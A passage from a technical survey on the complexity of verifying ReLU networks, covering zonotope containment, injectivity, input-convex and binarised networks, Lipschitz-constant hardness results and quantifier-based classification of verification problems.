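If Z⁺ lies inside Z⁻, it reaches no further than Z⁻ in any direction, so the output is never positive. If some point of Z⁺ lies outside Z⁻, a hyperplane separates this point from Z⁻, so Z⁺ reaches further than Z⁻ in the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane. The output is therefore positive somewhere exactly when Z⁺ is not contained in Z⁻.

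For example, consider

f(x) = ReLU(2x₁) − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Here Z⁺ is the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0), and Z⁻ is a hexagon with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 1). The point (2, 0) lies outside the hexagon, and f(1, −1) = 2 − 1 = 1. If the first term is changed to ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), the segment ends at the corner (2, 1) and stays inside the hexagon. The output is never positive in this case, because 2x₁ + x₂ is the sum of x₁ and x₁ + x₂, and the ReLU of a sum is at most the sum of the ReLUs.

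Deciding surjectivity, whether the network can output every real number, is equivalent to deciding positivity. Removing all biases changes the output by at most a constant, so it doesn't affect whether the output is unbounded in both directions. The bias-free output scales with the input, so the network is surjective exactly when its bias-free version has both a positive and a negative output. For one hidden layer, a polynomial-time algorithm by Froese, Grillo and Skutella finds a point with a non-zero output, if there is one. If that output is negative, it remains to decide whether another input gives a positive output. If it is positive, flipping the signs of all output weights gives the same problem.

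For deeper networks, the two problems can differ in hardness. With one-dimensional input, surjectivity is easy to decide at any depth, since it is enough to run the bias-free network on 1 and −1.

| Parameter | Positivity | Surjectivity |
|---|---|---|
| d, with k constant | W[k]-hard | W[k]-hard |
| k, with d = 1 | NP-hard, and W[t]-hard for every t | polynomial time |
| k, with d = 2 | NP-hard, and W[t]-hard for every t | NP-hard, and W[t]-hard for every t |

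Researchers in robotics and control studied zonotope containment before anyone connected it with neural networks. In *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem*, Kulmburg and Althoff proved that deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another is co-NP-complete. They also gave algorithms that take polynomial time if the dimension, or the number of generators of either zonotope, is constant. One method for constant dimension lists the corners of the first zonotope and checks with a linear program whether each lies in the second.

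Enumerating a zonotope's corners is a form of region enumeration. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) explains that each corner is the sum of the generators whose ReLUs are on in one region of the corresponding network. Without biases, all the hyperplanes pass through the origin, so there are only about n^(d−1) regions and as many corners.

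At the COLT conference in 2025, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problem*, asked whether two zonotope problems are FPT in the dimension: non-containment, and finding the point of a zonotope furthest from the origin in a given norm. The clique reduction settles the first, since it produces a network with one hidden layer and no biases, which is a pair of zonotopes. Non-containment is W[1]-hard in d, so it isn't FPT unless FPT = W[1]. Das and colleagues settled the second in August 2026 for the norms that were still open, with the same answer, and report several independent proofs, one of them by an AI pipeline. (The second problem corresponds to computing Lipschitz constants of certain convex networks.)

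A relaxed version of containment is to find the largest α such that α · Z⁺ fits inside Z⁻. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (2026) studies how closely algorithms can approximate α, up to a factor that depends on d. Such an approximation doesn't conflict with the hardness of approximating a network's maximum output within any factor, because it concerns the ratio between the contributions of the positive and negative ReLUs, which can be close to 1 whether their difference is slightly above or below zero.

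## Restrictions that make verification tractable

In the hard networks of the previous sections, many ReLUs can switch between active and inactive within the allowed region, and positive and negative weights offset each other. The narrow networks also store a whole assignment in the digits of a single number. Ruling out one of these features can make verification easy, as does fixing both the number of inputs and the number of layers.

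### Few undecided ReLUs

On a small input region, some ReLUs can't switch between on and off. Interval arithmetic finds many of them in polynomial time. It starts from the range of each input and computes a range for the argument of each ReLU, one layer at a time. A ReLU is always on if this range contains no negative numbers, always off if it contains no positive ones, and undecided otherwise. If u ReLUs are undecided, a verifier can answer a reachability question with at most 2ᵘ linear programs, however large the rest of the network is.

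The two-ReLU network from the first section needed four rows on the unit square. On the quarter of the square with ½ ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ ½, x₁ − x₂ ranges from 0 to 1 and 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 ranges from 0 to 1½. Both ReLUs are therefore on throughout the quarter, so y = 2 − 3x₁ − 3x₂ there, and one linear program finds the maximum of ½.

The same saving applies to mixed-integer programs. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), which deals with power systems, starts from a program with one binary variable per ReLU and uses interval arithmetic to tighten the bounds, after which only the undecided ReLUs need a binary variable.

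Interval arithmetic treats the neurons of a layer as if they varied independently, so it can leave a ReLU undecided even if that ReLU never switches. No polynomial-time method can avoid this unless P = NP, because the input to a ReLU in the second hidden layer is the output of a network with one hidden layer, and deciding whether such an output is ever positive is NP-hard. The exponent u is close to optimal. The one-layer reduction by Sälzer and Lange uses only 2v + m ReLUs for v variables and m clauses, so under the Exponential Time Hypothesis no algorithm can replace 2ᵘ with 2^(o(u)).

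### Linear and monotone networks

One linear program is enough to verify a linear network because there are no ReLUs that could be active or inactive. This requires the specification to be a conjunction of linear inequalities. If the specification can also include conditions such as "xᵢ = 0 or xᵢ = 1", a linear network can encode 3-SAT, with each clause as an inequality. Bollig notes that deciding whether linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or" have a solution is NP-complete even without a network.

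A ReLU network whose weights are all non-negative is monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers an output. Each output is therefore largest over a box when every input is at its upper bound and smallest when every input is at its lower bound. Two runs of the network are enough to check whether an output stays within an interval, even if every ReLU is undecided. Non-negative weights rule out V-shaped functions such as ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which the hardness proofs use to push inputs to 0 or 1.

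The input region has to be a box, because if the specification can link two inputs by x̄ = 1 − x, a positive weight on x̄ has the same effect as a negative weight on x.

Monotone outputs also don't make a classifier's robustness easy to verify, because robustness compares two outputs and the difference between two monotone functions need not be monotone. Maximising such a difference is NP-hard. 3-SAT remains NP-complete when each clause has either no negations or only negations, and the proof applies the reduction by Sälzer and Lange to these formulas. Rewriting ReLU(−s) as ReLU(s) − s then removes all negative weights inside the ReLUs. Collecting the added terms in one output and the subtracted terms in another gives two monotone outputs, whose difference can reach the target exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

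### Input-convex networks

An input-convex network may have negative weights in its first layer, but all later weights must be non-negative. Its output is then a convex function of the input. Replacing each equation h = ReLU(s) with the inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ s turns minimising the output into a single linear program. The inequalities allow h to be too large, but a larger h cannot lower the output, so the minimum stays the same.

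For example, take this network on the unit square:

y = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(2x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The program minimises h₁ + h₂ + h₃ subject to hᵢ ≥ 0 and

h₁ ≥ 2x₁ − x₂, h₂ ≥ 2x₂ − x₁, h₃ ≥ 1 − x₁ − x₂

Adding the last three inequalities gives h₁ + h₂ + h₃ ≥ 1, which is a short proof that y ≥ 1 everywhere. The point (⅓, ⅓) achieves this value, so it is the minimum. Linear programming duality provides a short proof like this for the minimum of every input-convex network, whereas safety proofs for general ReLU networks can probably be very long.

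The same program can't find the maximum, because the variables hᵢ have no upper bound. A convex function over a box reaches its maximum at a corner, and here the four corners give 1, 2, 2 and 2, so the maximum is 2. But a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, and finding the one with the largest output is NP-hard, because the earlier network for maximum cut is input-convex. For input-convex networks, verifying y ≥ t is therefore easy, while verifying y ≤ t is coNP-complete.

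Even so, maximising is easier than for general networks. Trying all corners takes 2ᵈ times a polynomial, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d at any depth. If the specification instead limits the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs, the region has only 2d corners and the maximum takes polynomial time. (The same difference between the two norms appears for Lipschitz constants of convex networks.)

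A network can also compute a convex function without having the required signs. Froese and colleagues show how to check convexity in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer. Each ReLU bends the output along the hyperplane where it switches, upwards or downwards depending on its output weight. The function is convex exactly when the bends along each hyperplane add up to an upward bend or cancel out. Froese and colleagues also prove that checking convexity is W[1]-hard in d for networks with two hidden layers.

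### Injectivity of a ReLU layer

A ReLU layer is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. This matters for recovering the input from the output, as in some generative models. Froese, Grillo and Skutella prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the 2024 paper from the previous section, that deciding whether a layer is injective is coNP-complete but fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension d.

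A criterion by Puthawala and colleagues allows us to ignore biases when checking whether a ReLU layer is injective. The layer is injective exactly when, in every region, the weight vectors of the ReLUs that are on include d linearly independent ones, where d is the input dimension. If they don't, the input can move in some direction without changing any output. The convex example has weight vectors (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −1). At (1, 0) only the first ReLU is on, and moving to (1.1, 0.2) leaves its output at 2 and the others off. Both inputs give (2, 0, 0), so the layer is not injective.

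The hardness proof turns a directed graph into a layer with one input xᵢ per node, one of them fixed at 0, and a ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) for each arc from i to j. The order of the input values determines which ReLUs are on. The weight vectors of the ReLUs that are on have full rank exactly when their arcs connect all the nodes. The layer therefore fails to be injective exactly when deleting some acyclic set of arcs disconnects the graph, which is NP-hard to decide.

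The algorithm searches for a region where too few independent ReLUs are on:

1. Keep a list of ReLUs assumed to be on, which restricts the search to a cone. At the start the list is empty.
2. Check with a linear program whether some point in the cone turns off every ReLU whose weight vector is independent of the list. If so, the layer is not injective.
3. Otherwise, at least one of those ReLUs is on at every point of the cone. By Helly's theorem, some d + 1 of them are enough to guarantee this. Try adding each of these to the list in turn.

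Each addition raises the rank by one, and a branch ends without success when the rank reaches d. The search tree therefore has at most about (d + 1)ᵈ branches. For 1,000 ReLUs and five inputs, this is 7,776, while the number of regions can reach about 8 × 10¹⁰. The search can stop after d additions because injectivity depends only on the rank. This shortcut doesn't work for positivity, which depends on the contributions of all the ReLUs that are on.

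The tractability disappears in deeper networks. Let f be a network that may or may not have a positive output, and consider the map that sends (x, t) to x together with

t − 2·ReLU(t) + 2·ReLU(t − f(x))

If f(x) is positive, this expression falls as t goes from 0 to f(x) and rises elsewhere, so t = −f(x) and t = f(x) give the same value. If f is never positive, the expression always increases with t. Froese and colleagues conclude that non-injectivity is W[k−1]-hard in d for networks with k hidden layers, for every constant k ≥ 2. They also count the output layer, so they state the result for three or more layers.

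They also describe the earlier algorithm as covering 2-layer networks, meaning one hidden layer and a linear output layer. But the algorithm tests only the hidden layer, and a linear output layer can map different hidden-layer outputs to the same value. For example, the pair ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) determines x, but their sum is |x|, which is the same for x and −x. The 2024 paper lists the case with a linear output layer as an open question.

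The clique reduction from the previous section suggests an answer, although neither paper draws this conclusion. In that reduction, f is the sum of T penalty and edge functions. If all inputs increase together, each function rises at a rate of at most 8. Just below an input that selects a clique, all T functions rise at this rate. If there is no clique, at least one function is 0 in every region, so f never rises faster than 8(T − 1). Now consider the network with inputs x and t, and outputs x and

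(8T − 4)t − f(x₁ + t, …, x_q + t)

The last output always increases with t if the graph has no clique. If the graph has a clique, the output decreases somewhere but increases for large t, so it takes some value twice. Non-injectivity is therefore W[1]-hard when parameterized by d, for networks with a single hidden layer followed by a linear output layer.

### Binarised networks and decision diagrams

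In a binarised network, the weights and activations are −1 or 1. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) translates the verification of these networks into Boolean satisfiability. Binarisation removes real-valued signals, but the number of possible inputs is still exponential in the number of input variables.

Another approach is to compile a network into a decision diagram and then use the diagram to answer many questions about the network. The compilation takes a lot of computation but is done only once. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) do this in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* for networks with inputs of 0 or 1 and step activations, which output 1 if their argument is at least 0 and otherwise 0. The weights can be any real numbers.

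An ordered binary decision diagram tests the inputs in a fixed order, following one of two arrows at each node according to that input's value, until it reaches a final 0 or 1. Such a diagram can represent, for example, a neuron that outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. If A and B are both 0, the output is 0, and if both are 1, the output is 1. If exactly one of them is 1, the output is 1 only when C = 0. The diagram needs one node for A, two for B and one for C.

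In general, such a diagram has to encode the running sum of the weights. With integer weights, its size is proportional to nW, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron and W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. If all weights are −1 or 1, nW is at most about 2n², or 20,000 for n = 100. For arbitrary real weights, the general bound is proportional to 2^(n/2), or about 10¹⁵ for the same n.

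Joining the neurons is the slow step. Combining two diagrams can multiply their sizes, so the diagram for the whole network can grow exponentially. Once it is built, Shi and colleagues can find, in time linear in its size, the smallest number of input flips that changes a decision. This amounts to finding the shortest path to the opposite answer, where an arrow has length 1 if it disagrees with the current input and 0 otherwise. For a general Boolean function, deciding whether at least k flips are needed is coNP-complete. The diagram also makes it easy to count the inputs with a given output, and *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses decision diagrams to answer such quantitative robustness questions about binarised networks.

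Shi and colleagues' method handled networks with hundreds of inputs, while an earlier method handled dozens. They also found two very accurate digit classifiers, trained on the same data, that differed greatly in robustness.

### Networks with a simple graph

Many hard graph problems become easy when the graph has small treewidth, a measure of how closely it resembles a tree. Algorithms for such graphs repeatedly cut the graph at a few nodes and tabulate the possible values there. This doesn't work for ReLU networks, because even a few neurons can take too many values to tabulate. Bournez and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete for networks of width 4. Two neighbouring layers of such a network contain at most eight neurons, so its treewidth is at most 7. Verification is therefore also NP-complete for networks of treewidth at most 7.

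Boolean signals avoid this problem. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) studies Boolean circuits with majority gates, which resemble binarised neurons. It proves that explaining a circuit's decision is fixed-parameter tractable in rank-width if the number of majority gates is constant. Rank-width is related to treewidth but can also be small for dense graphs. Requiring a constant number of majority gates is a severe restriction for a neural network, because it has such a gate at every neuron.

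Research on structural parameters has focused on training rather than verification. The survey *Parameterized Complexity in Machine Learning* (Ganian, 2025) has network training as one of its main subjects, and *Tractability via Low Dimensionality* (Ganian, Sommer and Sorge, 2026) uses treewidth to study the training of quantised networks.

### Which restrictions trained networks meet

Ordinary training produces weights of both signs and many sizes, so trained networks are unlikely to be linear, binarised or input-convex unless their designers impose one of these restrictions. Doing so usually reduces the range of functions the network can represent.

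A small number of undecided ReLUs is different, because it depends on the input region as well as the network. Suppose each input may change by at most ε. A first-layer ReLU with weights w₁, …, w_d and argument s at the original input can switch only if

|s| < ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

If no ReLU's argument is exactly 0 at the original input, a small enough ε leaves every ReLU decided, and a single linear program verifies the region. The number of undecided ReLUs, u, grows with ε at a rate that has to be measured for each network. Interval ranges tend to widen with depth, so deep networks can have many undecided ReLUs even on small regions.

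Training can also make networks easier to verify. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* sets many weights to zero and retrains the rest. With fewer weights, the sum on the right is usually smaller, so fewer ReLUs can switch. But the retrained network computes a different function, so a proof of its safety doesn't carry over to the original.

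## Computing the Lipschitz constant

The methods described so far verify one input region at a time, so a classifier needs a new proof for every image. A bound on how fast the output can change applies to every input. For a network f with one output, the Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of |f(x) − f(y)| to the distance between x and y, over all pairs of different inputs. If f(x) is m below the safety threshold, every input within distance m/L of x is safe too. Once L is known, certifying another input takes one run of the network and one division.

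### The steepest region

On each region with a fixed activation pattern, f(x) = a·x + b, and a step h within the region changes the output by a·h. The dual norm of a is the largest possible |a·h| for a step of length 1. It depends on how we measure the step:

- For the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ₁), it is the largest |aᵢ|.
- For Euclidean length (ℓ₂), it is the Euclidean length of a.
- For the largest change in any coordinate (ℓ∞), it is the sum of all |aᵢ|.

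In general, the dual of the ℓ_p norm is the ℓ_q norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm of the gradient over all regions. Froese and colleagues give a short proof. The constant can't be smaller, because every full-dimensional region has room for a small step in any direction. It can't be larger, because the straight line from x to y passes through finitely many regions, and in each one the output changes by at most the gradient's dual norm times the length of that piece.

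Here are the gradients of the network with two hidden neurons from the first section, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂:

| h₁ | h₂ | Gradient of y | Dual norm for ℓ₁ | for ℓ₂ | for ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | (1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| off | on | (−4, −2) | 4 | 4.47 | 6 |
| on | on | (−3, −3) | 3 | 4.24 | 6 |

The Lipschitz constants are therefore 4, about 4.47 and 6. At (¼, 0) the output is ¼, so the ℓ∞ constant guarantees y ≤ ½ if neither input changes by more than ¼ ÷ 6 = 1/24. This limit is smaller than necessary because the steep regions lie elsewhere. If neither input changes by more than ⅛, only h₁ is on. The local Lipschitz constant there is 2, which extends the guarantee to changes of up to ⅛.

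Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper bound that is easy to compute. In the ℓ∞ norm, this bound is 3 × 3 = 9 here instead of 6. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) surveys more elaborate estimates, including convex relaxations and integer programming.

### From exact values to any factor

Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the Euclidean Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer. Let σᵢ be 1 if the i-th ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. The gradient is a linear function of these values, so its squared length is a convex quadratic function of them. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, every activation pattern occurs for some input. Computing the constant then requires maximising the convex quadratic function over the corners of a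 hypercube. This is equivalent to minimising a concave quadratic function over the same corners, which is the NP-hard problem Virmaux and Scaman reduce from.

In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) study approximation in the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms for networks with two hidden layers. They show that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the local constant within a factor of N^(1−c), for any c > 0. The proof is a reduction from the problem of finding the largest set of graph nodes with no edges between them.

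Later work extended the hardness result to approximation within any factor. For a network f, ReLU(f(x)) is 0 everywhere exactly when f is never positive. Its Lipschitz constant is then 0, and otherwise it is positive, so approximating the constant within any factor is enough to decide whether f is ever positive. Deciding this is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and the outer ReLU adds a second, so the approximation is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers.

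A Lipschitz constant of 0 means that the network ignores its input, whereas an output of 0 has no special role, which is why a similar result for output bounds meant little. The zero and nonzero cases can also be far apart. In the clique network from the section on input dimension, the outer ReLU outputs 1 at an input that selects a clique and 0 after one coordinate moves by ⅛. The constant is therefore at least 8 if a clique exists and 0 if not.

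This argument doesn't work for one hidden layer, because a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether such a network is 0 everywhere. For exact computation, Froese and colleagues instead turn the existence of a clique into a small difference in slope. Their clique network f is a sum of T functions with values between 0 and 1, and every function is positive at once only near an input that selects a clique. They add an input t that shifts all the others together:

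h(x, t) = f(x₁ + Tt, …, x_q + Tt)

Each of the T functions is either flat or has slope ±8T in t. Just below an input that selects a clique, they all rise together, so their sum has slope 8T². If there is no clique, every region has at least one flat function. The other T − 1 each contribute at most 8(T + 1) to the dual norm of the gradient, whichever norm we choose, so the constant is at most 8T² − 8. In the earlier example with three colours, T = 6, so the constant is at least 288 if there is a clique and at most 280 otherwise.

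Exact computation is therefore NP-hard and W[1]-hard in d for one hidden layer and every p in (0, ∞]. For p below 1, the constant is the same as for p = 1. For k hidden layers, exact computation is W[k]-hard in d, and approximation within any factor is W[k−1]-hard in d for every constant k ≥ 2. The approximation result is one level lower because the outer ReLU uses up a layer. The paper's abstract gives W[k] for approximation too, but the theorem and its proof support only W[k−1].

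Exact values are still worth computing for some networks. In *ExLipBaB*, Splittgerber (2026) presents a branch-and-bound algorithm for piecewise linear networks. He argues that some robustness analyses need the constant only once, so a long computation is acceptable, and that designers of faster estimation methods need exact values for comparison. LipMIP, an earlier exact method, assumes the ℓ₁ or ℓ∞ norm.

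### Input-convex networks

The slope of a convex function never decreases as you move along a straight line, so an input-convex network is steepest far from the origin, where its biases no longer matter. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest output of the bias-free network over all inputs of length at most 1.

As in the previous section, we only need to check the corners of the region that these inputs form. The region has 2d corners for the ℓ₁ norm, at 1 and −1 on each axis, and 2ᵈ for the ℓ∞ norm. Froese and colleagues use linear programs to obtain the same result, that the L₁ constant can be computed in polynomial time and the L∞ constant is fixed-parameter tractable in d, at any depth.

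Take the convex network from the previous section,

y = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(2x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

Without the bias, its output is 2 at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the L₁ constant is 2. Its largest output at the corners of the box is 3, which occurs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the L∞ constant is 3.

Computing the L∞ Lipschitz constant is still NP-hard when the input dimension d can grow. The reduction from maximum cut uses an input-convex network without biases, whose maximum over the box [−1, 1]^d is twice the maximum cut.

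### The longest vector in a zonotope

The Euclidean unit ball has no corners, so this method fails for the L₂ constant. With one hidden layer, we can use zonotopes instead. After rescaling, the bias-free network is a sum of terms ReLU(wᵢ · x), and its output at x is the maximum of z · x over all points z in the zonotope with generators wᵢ. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) show in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* that the L₂ constant is the length of the longest vector in this zonotope. Such a vector is always a sum of some of the generators, so the problem is to choose the weight vectors with the longest sum. We needn't check whether the corresponding ReLUs can all be active at the same input. In the example, the generators are (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −1). The longest sum has length √5, which the first generator attains alone.

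A construction with graphs shows why choosing the vectors is hard. In *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, Li, Liu and You (2026) study how sharply the solution of an optimisation problem reacts to its parameters. One of their reductions contains a network with an input for each edge of a graph and a ReLU for each vertex. Each edge's input has weight 1 at one end of the edge, −1 at the other and 0 at every other vertex. If we add the weight vectors of a set of vertices, edges inside the set cancel and edges that leave it contribute 1 or −1. The squared length of the sum is therefore the number of edges that leave the set, and the L₂ constant is the square root of the largest such number, which is the graph's maximum cut. For a cycle with five vertices, the maximum cut is 4, so the constant is 2.

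The NP-hardness of approximating maximum cut within any factor below 1.138, which OpenAI proved in October 2026, therefore carries over. Approximating the L₂ constant within any constant factor below √1.138, or about 1.067, is NP-hard even for input-convex networks with one hidden layer. (This is an inference from the two results.)

These networks have one input for each edge of the graph. For small d, listing the zonotope's corners takes about n^(d−1) steps, and until July 2026 no public result showed whether the exponent had to depend on d. The clique network didn't settle this, because its spikes need negative output weights.

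Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana replace the spikes with polygons inscribed in a circle. For example, the points (0, 1), (−3/5, 4/5) and (−4/5, 3/5) and their negatives are the corners of a hexagon in the unit circle. Up to a shift, this hexagon is the zonotope generated by three of its edges. Its corners are its longest vectors, since every other point is closer to the centre. Polygons with more corners can encode a choice among any number of options in just two dimensions.

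The reduction is from a problem about a pattern graph with q vertices, each with three neighbours, and a large host graph whose vertices are divided into q groups, one for each pattern vertex. The problem is to decide whether one can choose a host vertex from each group so that whenever two pattern vertices share an edge, the host vertices chosen for them do too. The reduction uses one polygon for each pattern vertex, with corners that represent host vertices, and one for each pattern edge, with corners that represent host edges.

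Each corner also encodes its host vertices as unit vectors in extra coordinates that the polygons share. If the corners chosen from a vertex polygon and an edge polygon encode the same host vertex, the two unit vectors can add up to a vector of length 2. Otherwise the sum is shorter. The longest vector therefore reaches a certain length exactly when all the choices are consistent. The construction needs 11q + 1 dimensions regardless of the size of the host graph, so computing the L₂ constant is W[1]-hard in d.

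Das and colleagues get by with 2q dimensions in a reduction from cliques with q colours. This rules out running times of ρ(d) · N^(o(d)) under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, while Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana's bound has d/log d in place of d. Das and colleagues also extend the result to every rational p strictly between 1 and ∞. Their method shrinks each vector x of the Euclidean zonotope by a small factor ε and replaces it with the vector (1 + εx, 1 − εx), which has twice as many coordinates. Since

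(1 + t)^p + (1 − t)^p ≈ 2 + p(p − 1)t²

for small t, the new vector's ℓ_p norm is largest where the Euclidean length of x is largest. At p = 1 the factor p(p − 1) is 0 and the argument breaks down, as it should, because finding the vector with the largest ℓ₁ norm is fixed-parameter tractable.

Das and colleagues write that language models found the first versions of their reductions in May 2026, from rather basic prompts. The proofs had gaps and were hard to follow, and further prompting didn't make them clearer. The researchers worked out the geometric ideas themselves.

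### Fixed and variable accuracy

Approximating the L₂ constant of an input-convex network is easier if the accuracy is fixed. Let R be the constant and u the direction of the longest vector. The bias-free network outputs R at u, and at least R cos θ at any unit vector at an angle θ to u. We can therefore spread directions over the sphere so that every point is within θ of one of them, run the network on each and take the largest output. For an error of 1 per cent, θ can be about 8°, and in two dimensions 23 directions are enough.

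An error of ε allows an angle of about √(2ε), so in d dimensions the number of directions grows like (1/√ε)^(d−1). This number doesn't depend on the size of the network, which makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable in d for any fixed ε. Das and colleagues report that Cao, Qi and Wang found a deterministic algorithm with this dependence on ε. Froese and colleagues instead use random sampling to replace the zonotope with one that has only about d log d/ε² generators, then list its corners.

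If ε is part of the input, d appears in the exponent again. Making ε a hundred times smaller multiplies the number of directions by 10^(d−1), which is a billion for d = 10. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that no deterministic algorithm runs in time g(d) times a polynomial in N and 1/ε, unless FPT = W[1]. In their reduction, the lengths of the longest vectors in the yes and no cases differ by a fraction that shrinks only polynomially. Such an algorithm could therefore tell the two cases apart with a polynomially large 1/ε, which would solve the exact problem. To bound the difference, they show that for m options, a vector's squared length falls by a fraction of at least 1/(6(m² + 1)²) when it misses the corners of a polygon.

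### One input and many layers

When a network has a single input, the regions are intervals and all norms agree, but a deep network can have exponentially many intervals. In June 2026, Li and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the Lipschitz constant of such networks within a factor below 22/21, unless P = NP. They reduce from Max-2-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many two-literal clauses as possible.

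For v variables, the construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 2ᵛ equal parts, one for each assignment. Let Tⱼ be the zigzag from the section on narrow networks, folded j times, with T₀(x) = x. The signal for variable i is

bᵢ(x) = Tᵢ(ReLU(2T_(v−i)(x) − 1))

The ReLU cuts off the lower half of the inner zigzag, and the outer zigzag splits what remains into narrow tents. In each of the 2ᵛ parts, bᵢ is either 0 throughout, which represents false, or a tent of height 1 with slopes ±2^(v+1), which represents true. Negating the ReLU's argument gives the signal for the negated variable.

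All the tents in one part have the same shape, so the maximum of two signals is a tent if at least one of them is. This computes a clause. Adding up the clauses multiplies the tent by the number of true clauses, and the Lipschitz constant is 2^(v+1) times the largest number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy. For the clauses X₁ ∨ X₂, ¬X₁ ∨ X₂ and ¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂, the slopes are as follows:

| Part of the interval | X₁ | X₂ | True clauses | Slopes |
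|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to ¼ | false | false | 2 | ±16 |
| ¼ to ½ | true | false | 2 | ±16 |
| ½ to ¾ | true | true | 2 | ±16 |
| ¾ to 1 | false | true | 3 | ±24 |

The constant is 24, so some assignment satisfies all three clauses. The narrow networks of Bournez and colleagues needed extra layers to filter out inputs that encode nothing. Here no filter is needed, because every part of the interval encodes an assignment and the slope has constant magnitude within each part.

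In September 2026, Froese and colleagues extended the hardness result from factors below 22/21 to every factor. For networks with one input, approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard, and W[t]-hard in the number of layers for every t. Their proof again puts a ReLU after a network that may never be positive. If it never is, the output is constant and the Lipschitz constant is zero. In the networks of Li and colleagues, the Lipschitz constant is at least 2^(v+1) as long as the formula has a clause, so their weaker result applies even to networks known to have a large Lipschitz constant.

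## Equivalence, monotonicity, backdoors and counting

A Lipschitz constant compares a network's outputs at two inputs. Many other properties involve more than one input or network, such as whether a compressed network still agrees with the original, whether a credit score can fall when income rises, or whether some hidden trigger makes a classifier give the same answer for every image. For ReLU networks, a theorem of logic bounds the complexity of all these questions based only on how they combine "for all" and "there exists".

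### Patterns of "for all" and "there exists"

The logic of real addition consists of statements about real numbers built from linear inequalities with rational coefficients, using "and", "or", "not", "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). A statement can add variables and multiply them by constants, but it can't multiply two variables together.

A ReLU with argument s and output h fits into this logic, because h = ReLU(s) means

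(s ≥ 0 and h = s) or (s ≤ 0 and h = 0)

Joining these conditions for all neurons gives a formula that describes a complete run of the network and is about as long as the network's description. The input determines the neurons' values, so quantifying over them adds no alternation between ∃ and ∀. Reachability therefore has the pattern ∃x and safety the pattern ∀x.

The polynomial hierarchy sorts decision problems by the same patterns, but its quantifiers range over strings of polynomial length instead of real numbers. Its first level consists of NP (∃) and coNP (∀). A problem is in Σ₂P if the answer is yes exactly when there is a string u such that, for all strings v, a polynomial-time check accepts u and v together. Π₂P reverses the order to "for all u there is a v". Each further alternation adds a level, and the whole hierarchy lies inside PSPACE. If Σ₂P equaled Π₂P, all higher levels would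 equal them too. Most theorists believe that the hierarchy doesn't collapse in this way.

Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that deciding statements of real addition with a fixed number of alternations is complete for the matching level of the polynomial hierarchy. This isn't obvious, because a real number can have infinitely many digits, too many for an algorithm to guess. But in a statement of the form ∃u ∀v, the values of u that work form a union of polyhedra, defined by possibly exponentially many inequalities whose coefficients each have polynomial length. If any u works, then one with polynomially many digits also works, and an algorithm can guess it. The simplest case of this argument gives the length bound for counterexamples to linear specifications.

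In his September 2026 paper on security properties, Wurm uses Sontag's theorem to classify a range of questions about ReLU networks. He writes that a property lies at the level of its pattern "and nowhere else", but for a single property the theorem gives only an upper bound. For example, "f and g agree on every input" has the pattern ∀x, which puts it in coNP. If f and g have one hidden layer each, the question is in P, because f − g is again a network with one hidden layer, and it can be zero everywhere only if its bends cancel along every hyperplane. (The theorem also requires the weights to be constants, since an unknown weight would multiply an unknown signal.)

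### Two copies of the network

A property that compares two runs becomes an ordinary reachability question if we place two copies of the network side by side. Take the two-ReLU network from the first section, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂, and ask whether y can fall when x₁ rises. The second copy has the same weights and the same x₂, but its own first input x₁′ and its own output y′. The question is whether some input to the combined network satisfies

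0 ≤ x₁ ≤ x₁′ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 and y − y′ > 0

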